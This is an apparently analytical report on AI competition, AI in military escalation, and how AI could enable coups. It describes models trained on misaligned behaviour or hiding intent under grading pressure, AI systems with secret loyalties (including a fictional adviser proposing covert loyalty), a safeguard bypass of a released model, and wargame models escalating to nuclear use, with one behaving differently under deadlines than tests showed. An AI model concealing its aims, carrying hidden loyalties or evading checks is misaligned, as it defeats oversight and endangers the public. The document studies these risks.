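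METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how secrecy can affect outsiders' judgement. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

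Some known lapses are serious. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which could teach a model to write what graders like and hide what it intends to do.

Neither the review nor these lapses show that competition was the cause. Engineers also make mistakes when they have no rivals, and a company that wanted only to win could have published much less. But the review does suggest why racing matters. If limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, a company that makes its models more capable reduces its margin of safety. It then needs better alignment or safeguards to restore that margin, and a race leaves less time to develop them.

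Staff feel this pressure directly. In 2025 Sergey Brin urged Google's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which, according to Abraham and colleagues, he called necessary to win the AGI race. Tired people make more mistakes, and people who think their company is in a race may be slower to ask for a delay. Others resign, and the company loses some of its most cautious people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the safety researchers who left OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, complaining that the companies were putting release dates ahead of safety.

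In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their appeal to the government, rather than to their employers alone, suggests that many of them see the race as a coordination failure that no single company can solve. Because the signatories were self-selected, the letter is weak evidence of how common this view is among AI staff in general.

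A race can also give the least careful developer the most influence. If several groups could build superintelligence and each decides for itself whether doing so is safe, the most optimistic group will probably go first, and it may have underestimated the risk. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Several of the projects were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 could never afford today's largest training runs, so the number of developers that matter is much smaller, at least for now.

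### Should a careful developer try to stay ahead?

Some people who worry about alignment want a responsible developer to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the country could use part of its lead to do extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

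Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this view some support. When all teams know each other's skill, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and takes all of them if its lead is large enough. If the leader slowed down and lost its lead before the final stage, the winner would take fewer precautions. On this view, a careful company that drops out may only leave the race to others.

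But a lead helps alignment only if the leader is willing to slow down to work on it. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has made "global AI dominance" its aim while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. A leader may also not know how large its lead is, especially if rivals keep their best models secret.

Aschenbrenner's plan also faces the dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe. An American lead long enough for careful alignment work could frighten China into attacking, while a shorter one might leave no time for that work. Rendall and colleagues write that Aschenbrenner seems to assume America could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting American terms or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

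Brundage observes that some AI companies see themselves as safer or more transparent versions of their competitors. If several companies each decide that they are the careful one that must win, more companies end up competing. In Gan's model, each additional company gives the others more reason to race, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually raise the risk.

Staying ahead therefore makes most sense for a developer that already has a clear lead, has promised how it will use that lead, and can show others that it is keeping the promise. The same argument is a much weaker reason to start a new company or a government crash programme.

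### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The American case for racing usually relies on the claim that China is already racing, for which there is little public evidence. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't talk or behave in public as though it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation.

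There is some evidence on the other side. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this plan to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. But a company can invest that much for ordinary commercial reasons, and the plan doesn't show that the Chinese government has made superintelligence a national goal. The government could still be running a secret programme despite its public restraint.

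China may also have less reason to race than the United States. Abraham and colleagues note that China may be focusing on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States focuses on building the most advanced models. A country that expects to do well by adopting AI later has a high B. If China put B at 8 and A at 10, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 1.6 to 0.4. China would then prefer caution even with a shared cost of only 1, if it saw at least a 40 per cent chance that the United States would hold back.

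The United States has not consistently treated the competition as a race either. It has loosened its export controls several times and now allows Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. On balance, the evidence points more to intense commercial competition, with growing support from both governments, than to a race between two states to build superintelligence.

This could change if either government comes to believe otherwise. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, a government should be cautious if it thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back, but should race if it puts the chance at 50 per cent. A false report that China is racing could lower American leaders' estimate from 60 to 50 per cent. China would then see the United States speed up and would have a good reason to do the same.

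## What have simulated crises and recent wars shown about AI and escalation?

A false report can cause harm much faster in a military crisis than in a race that lasts for years. Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft reports, so AI's errors and tendencies could affect whether a confrontation grows into a war. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises. Since February 2026, a real war has also provided evidence, as the United States has used AI heavily against Iran.

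### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since released much stronger models.

One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven scenarios included a dispute that nervous allies were watching, a contest for rare minerals, and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

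In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. Whichever side chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game.

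Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a strike on a military target, in 20 games, and the level of threatening the other side's cities in 16 (76 per cent). The table counts each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
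|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

These figures probably overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because they count every action at or above a given level, and two of the options above a tactical strike are only threats. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike scenario. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the top of the scale.

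In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but it is partly due to the simulation's rules. According to the bargaining theory of war, two states can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In the simulation, one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, so there was little to bargain over.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with deadlines. If those six wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, the chance of losing all four open-ended games would have been only about 3 per cent. On the last turn of the minerals contest, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a tactical strike and won. The deadline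 games also used different scenarios, so the wording of the scenarios may have affected its behaviour as well as the time limit. Either way, a safety test without deadlines would have made the model look much more restrained than it was.

### Did the models fear a closing window?

Two of the scenarios set a rising power against a declining one. Payne reports that in all of these games the models reasoned about windows of opportunity and about acting before the balance shifted, but the paper's tables imply that there were only six such games.

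The instructions had also suggested the idea, telling the rising state that this was its moment to challenge the established order and the declining state that appearing weak would speed up its decline. Claude, playing the rising state, wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". In the commitment-problem account of war, however, the declining state, not the rising one, has a reason to fight early. A model that attacks early as the rising power may just be doing what its instructions suggest, so these games are weak evidence that AI would push a government towards preventive war.

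An experiment with older models suggests the opposite. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) wrote 640 short scenarios that varied seven facts, such as the likely number of deaths and the chance of victory. He asked GPT-4o mini 100 times per scenario whether to intervene, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). The average answer was 35. Strong public support at home raised it by about 26 points and a good chance of victory by about 23, but a closing window of opportunity made little difference in most settings.

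Larger models gave the closing window more weight. The models also differed widely in how willing they were to fight, with average scores of 2 for GPT-4o and 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A government could have received very different advice depending on which of these two it asked. In two settings that resemble a war over Taiwan, GPT-4o mini gave average scores of 30 for invading the island and 43 for fighting to defend it.

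### What a simulation can show

The earliest studies of this kind date from 2024. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as history.

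The comparison with experts is still valuable because Payne's tournament had no human players. Without people playing under the same rules, we can't tell how much of the aggression came from the models. The scoring system rewarded the more extreme move, so people playing for points might have escalated too. Nuclear use in 20 of 21 games looks shocking because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders have never faced such a scoring system.

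Some of the instructions also strongly encouraged escalation. Those for the first-strike scenario stated that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that hesitating meant annihilation. Payne replies that the same instructions led to very different behaviour. In the scenario with the watching allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities and finished in 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond a vague nuclear warning. An earlier study of nearly 32,000 choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas found similar differences between the three companies' models. So the instructions can't fully explain the models' behaviour, and training probably matters too.

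The stakes were fictional as well. A model may treat an imaginary war as a strategy puzzle and draw on Cold War writing that discussed tactical nuclear weapons as usable. These games can't show whether it would be more careful if it believed that real people would die.

Finally, the models in the tournament made the decisions themselves. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They are more likely to help choose targets, judge how an opponent will react, or draft messages in a crisis. Aggressive advice from a model does less harm if officials have the time and confidence to reject it, but in the Iran war they had very little time.

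### The Maven system in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that helps commanders plan attacks by combining more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and intercepted signals. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for striking them.

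The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), but this speed did not bring victory. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success. This fits the view that AGI might win battles without winning wars, although the systems used in Iran were far from AGI.

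On the first day, two American missiles destroyed a girls' elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on interviews with unnamed officials who took part in the investigation.

The officials described a series of smaller failures. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main intelligence database still listed it as military. Satellite images had shown separate walls and entrances since about 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Before the attack, Maven cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to a few minutes. Some staff expected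 Maven to flag out-of-date information, though the officials didn't know why they expected this.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, which might have caught the error, by about 90 per cent. The team at the command that ran the war went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school before the strike, and the officials couldn't say whether a review would have saved it.

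AI's share of the blame for the strike is disputed. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that checks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies, which has reportedly caught some errors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people and their old data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

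A targeting team without AI could have made the same mistake. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But AI may have made the error at Minab harder to catch, because it allowed commanders to approve more targets than their staff could check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine produced it.

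### A false report about a Chinese ship

The Minab strike happened during an existing war, but another error that spring could have started a confrontation between nuclear powers. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, according to a CNN investigation covered in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

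Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and sent it out. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the incident "almost started a war."

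That may be an exaggeration, since China could have answered a boarding with a protest. CNN also couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying. Still, the case shows one way AI can make an error more dangerous. A chatbot's guess would normally invite some doubt, but the second use of AI removed the signs that it was a guess. Officials who were used to trusting such reports had no obvious reason to question this one.

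### More cyberattacks, but not new ones

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency said that they used known methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

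Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

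None of this shows that AI can disable a country's army or power grid, as a decisive first strike would require. The greater danger may be that a government escalates by mistake. If it finds intruders in its power network during a crisis, it has to decide whether they are criminals or a rival preparing for war. More intrusions mean more chances to get this wrong, even if every attack uses a familiar method.

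### Can smaller wars draw in great powers?

Most research on AI and war concerns great powers fighting each other directly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether researchers have paid too little attention to civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

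They test three hypotheses: that smaller conflicts make war between great powers more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI. For the first, they use two models. One follows a single conflict and multiplies four terms:

rate of smaller conflicts × chance that great powers join opposing sides × chance that this leads to escalation × chance that attempts to calm it fail

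As an invented example, if great powers take opposing sides in 20 per cent of smaller conflicts, 30 per cent of those escalate, and diplomacy then fails 5 per cent of the time, 0.3 per cent of smaller conflicts become great-power wars. If AI left diplomats less time and their failure rate rose to 10 per cent, the risk would double to 0.6 per cent, even though diplomacy would still work nine times out of ten.

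The other model covers indirect effects. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and then by a factor for the extent to which smaller conflicts destabilise relations between the great powers, where 1 means no effect. Smaller conflicts could raise this factor by breaking up alliances, spreading disinformation, or giving states a place to test AI weapons that their rivals then rush to match.

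The Cold War is the main evidence against the first hypothesis, because none of its dozens of proxy wars led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high but that leaders managed it, helped by direct lines of communication and hours to decide. The record is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. If each of 40 proxy wars had carried a 2 per cent chance of a superpower war, the world would have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one. The count of zero also depends on how we define a great power, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea.

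Proxies can also prevent escalation, because they let a great power pursue limited aims without sending its own army. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the conflict became far more dangerous when Russia invaded openly in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that AI is somewhat likely to make escalation from proxy wars more common, but that the increase may be small.

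On terrorism, they think fighters who learn skills in a war can take them elsewhere. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and some cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. But the attacks had already increased before those reports, and the skills involved were human ones. The most speculative hypothesis, about loss of control, is that a desperate government or militia would deploy AI it couldn't reliably control, much as companies racing each other might cut back on testing.

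Five variables recur across these arguments: the quality of information, the time available for decisions, how threatened great powers feel, how widely AI capabilities spread, and how far norms erode. Kempkey and colleagues think these deserve attention first because improving one could reduce several risks.

They set out to test whether the catastrophic risk from smaller conflicts is within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power conflict. But they don't estimate the risk from great-power conflict, so they decline to give a ratio. They also judge only the direction of each effect, not its size. Their analysis supports their modest conclusion that researchers shouldn't assume a large gap between the two risks, but it doesn't show that the gap is small.

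### Escalation by error and by choice

Conflicts can escalate because people act too fast on bad information or because a leader decides that fighting is the best option. AI could contribute to both, but they require different remedies.

Errors become more dangerous when there are more of them and less time to check each one. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. If staff had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking any one of these for a real attack, the chance of at least one such mistake over the period would have been about 11 per cent. If having less time to check raised the chance for each alarm to 1 in 1,000, the overall chance would have been about 68 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also warns that AI may shorten response times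 and make failures harder to deal with.

It also helps if a government can admit a mistake and be believed. In 18 of the 21 games in Payne's tournament, accidents made a model's action more escalatory than the one it had selected. The models were instructed to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Slower procedures, independent checks and direct lines between governments could reduce this danger.

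They would do much less to stop a leader who wants to fight. If state B is convinced that state A will soon dominate it, an extra week gives B time to plan a better attack. Changing B's mind would take a deal it could trust, or a change in what it expects to gain or lose. The evidence that AI encourages decisions to attack is still thin. It comes mostly from games in which models were instructed to press their advantage. The reporting on Maven concerns how the United States chose its targets in Iran, not why President Trump ordered the attack.

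A real crisis could easily involve both. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, the boarding would have been an error, but China's leaders would then have had to choose how to respond.

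## How could AI let a few people seize and keep power?

In the Iran war, people still had to approve the targets, and American officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship once they noticed the error. Rulers also depend on people's cooperation at home. A president who tries to cancel an election will fail if enough police, officials and workers refuse to help. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of all these people, so rulers would no longer need their help.

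### Why coups have needed people

In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of it to replace the government. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In an executive coup, a head of state dismantles the courts, legislature and other bodies that limit the office's power. Venezuela had been a healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

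Coup plotters don't need most of the army on their side at the start. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he finds Naunihal Singh's explanation in the book *Seizing Power* fairly compelling. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the generals support them, which tends to come true if nobody contradicts it.

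Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer would lose 10 points by ending up on the losing side and another 4 in self-respect by joining plotters he despises. If the coup has a probability p of succeeding, he loses 10(1 − p) + 4 on average by joining and 10p by resisting. He joins if p is above 0.7, even though he would rather the coup failed. Stronger loyalty raises this threshold, and if he would lose 10 or more points in self-respect by joining, he won't join however likely the coup is to succeed. A robot built to obey the plotters would join whatever the odds.

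People who seize power also need the rest of society to cooperate afterwards. Davidson describes soldiers in Ghana who took power but became so unpopular that they handed it back to a more democratic government. With sufficiently capable AI, the soldiers might have run the ministries and factories without the people who refused to cooperate.

Replacing people with AI would also help a ruler stay in power. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is true of some oil-rich governments today. The ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who had helped with the coup, and to pursue the same goals long afterwards.

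### Three risk factors

Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and with robots that can fully replace soldiers. No army has such robots yet. One estimate puts the cost of running a humanoid robot at about $18 an hour, which might fall below $1 with mass production. To replace soldiers, robots would also have to become much more skilled.

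An AI workforce could be openly loyal to whoever holds an office. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival state, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The demand would sound reasonable, because today's military AI follows instructions while its human operators judge what is legal. If the developers train the robots to follow both the head of state and the law, and nobody specifies which comes first, some robots may carry out an illegal order. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control over the army, but he isn't confident that its text rules out a robot army that obeys only the president.

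AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the army or ministry that bought them while working for someone else. The greatest risk comes from executives at AI companies, especially once AI does most of the research and few engineers are left to notice a hidden loyalty. Disloyal systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors. Researchers have already built models that conceal their aims, but in 2025 Forethought judged the deception basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models.

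The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI, which could give a small group better plans, weapons and hacking abilities than everyone else. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to train the best models, and a company that automates its research first could pull further ahead. Inside each company, access may also narrow as models become more dangerous and AI replaces the researchers who used them. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access to save time, or a head of state could do so in the name of national security.

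### Routes to power

A head of state whose robot army obeyed every order would have the most direct way to seize power. The robots could occupy the capital without any human soldier's agreement. Someone outside the chain of command could do the same by secretly building loyalty to themselves into the robots, or by hacking them if enough shared the same weaknesses.

A company could instead build its own military force. Today this would take many people a long time, and one of them would reveal the plan. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces all its employees with AI, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

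A leader could start gradually dismantling the checks on power well before robots can fight. Governments rarely have enough staff to enforce every law against everyone. With cheap AI, a president could have every opponent's taxes and permits examined and would probably find some genuine offences. Each prosecution might be lawful on its own. The president could also replace the staff of an electoral commission with obedient AI, and could plan campaigns and find legal loopholes using better AI than the opposition's.

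Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus combines all three risk factors. In 2030 the US government puts frontier AI development under a single authority led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, which removes the people most likely to report what he does next. As the project approaches superintelligence, Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn it into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the secret loyalty because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs.

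The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that the project's AI has compromised. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals can't override the machines.

Reeves doesn't start out wanting to be a dictator, which makes the story more believable. But a human research team, a second company able to check his models, or weapons from independent suppliers could have stopped him. The story also skips a difficult engineering problem. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to control different weapons, and he doesn't know whether a developer's models could secretly make them all obey one person. Military contractors would review the designs, and a test invented years later could expose a hidden loyalty in a stored copy of an old model.

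### Surveillance in democracies and autocracies

Governments already use much simpler AI to watch and sort people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) follows six systems through ten stages, from the original idea to oversight and current use: number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and the Chinese platform flags people in Xinjiang for the police to investigate.

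Sania and colleagues found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary greatly between types of government. Governments pooled administrative data for use by the police, and weak rules failed to deter misuse. Some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. Splitting a system between several organisations didn't necessarily make it safer, because each could leave responsibility to the others.

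We can't tell from these cases how common the problems are, because Sania and colleagues chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that had enough public documents in English to study. The six systems make coercion easier, which makes it easier to concentrate power, but they aren't evidence that power has become more concentrated in any of the six countries.

The study also found that human oversight could become meaningless if users fail to follow procedures. Even before AI replaces anyone, then, human refusal is a weaker check on government abuse of power than it seems, because an official who approves whatever the computer suggests does little to prevent it.

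### The gap between internal and public models

Exclusive access to powerful AI already exists to some extent. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The Axios report was based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies. An Anthropic mathematician reportedly used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

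Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This might stop criminals from misusing the models, but it would widen the gap between the companies and everyone else. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

For now, the gap concentrates capability, which makes a concentration of political power possible but doesn't show that one has happened. At least two companies have such models, and the people who still work with them can raise the alarm. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the worried employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Axios would have had far fewer potential sources if AI had already replaced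 most of the staff.

### The government switches off a model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

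The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, while Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

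The US had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals. Using a model over the internet may not count as an export, since the user never receives the model itself.

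The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a letter from the commerce secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, which leaves the next company without clear guidance.

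OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing new models.

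The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to the best AI models and deny it to the other's. The scenario is hypothetical and the think tank strongly opposes the administration, but no published rule would clearly prevent a president from doing this.

In this case, a few officials used concentrated power to cause a service with hundreds of millions of users to shut down within hours, under no published standard. This was far from a coup. Anthropic objected in public, another party challenged the order in court, and the shutdown lasted only 19 days. The officials also didn't take the models for their own exclusive use. The same power could even prevent a coup, since a government that can switch off a company's model can stop the company from using it to seize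 control.

### Who could stop a coup?

AI capabilities spread, which makes exclusive access harder to keep. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. A government or rival company with nearly equal AI could detect a plot or defend itself against hacking. But a lag of a few months might matter much more during an intelligence explosion.

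Equally capable AI would also do little to help opponents of a president with a loyal robot army because, as Davidson told Filan, they can't install their own software on robots the government controls. Spreading AI widely therefore protects better against a company or a secret group than against someone who already commands the army.

Competition between companies has similar limits. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup, which he attributes to two obstacles: soldiers have to operate the weapons, and armies buy from several firms, which would all have to take part. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, but buying AI from several companies could preserve the second. A company would find a coup much harder if a rival's AI controlled half of the army. But a head of state could still order every supplier to provide obedient systems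 and give the contracts to those that agreed.

Singh's theory is somewhat reassuring, because robots can't make people regard a new ruler as legitimate. Davidson thinks even a president with a robot army would avoid using more force than necessary, since public support would still be useful. But he suggests that plotters might need only 10 per cent of the robots if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

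AI could also make people expect a coup to succeed. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the army already supports the coup. Each officer then has a reason to go along, even if most of them would have resisted together.

Davidson thinks executive coups are worryingly likely in the long run in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders start with so much power. He calls company coups more speculative, since they have few precedents and the plotters would have to hide what they were doing. That ordering seems right, because a company would have to deceive even its most careful customer, whereas a leader already in office can openly demand obedience.

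### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and wider access to information and capabilities. Different routes to power require different rules, and each rule has a weakness.

| Route | Proposed rule | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robots loyal to a leader | Divide control of the robots and train them to refuse illegal orders | Officials may disagree about what the law allows |
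| Hidden loyalties | Use several suppliers and audit their models | The suppliers may all rely on one company's AI |
| Hacking | Secure critical systems before releasing powerful hacking AI | Insiders may exploit flaws instead of fixing them |
| A private army | Oversee weapons research and factories that could make weapons | Civilian factories may switch to weapons quickly |
| Gradual dismantling of checks | Ban partisan use of government AI and share strategic AI widely | A leader may change the law first |

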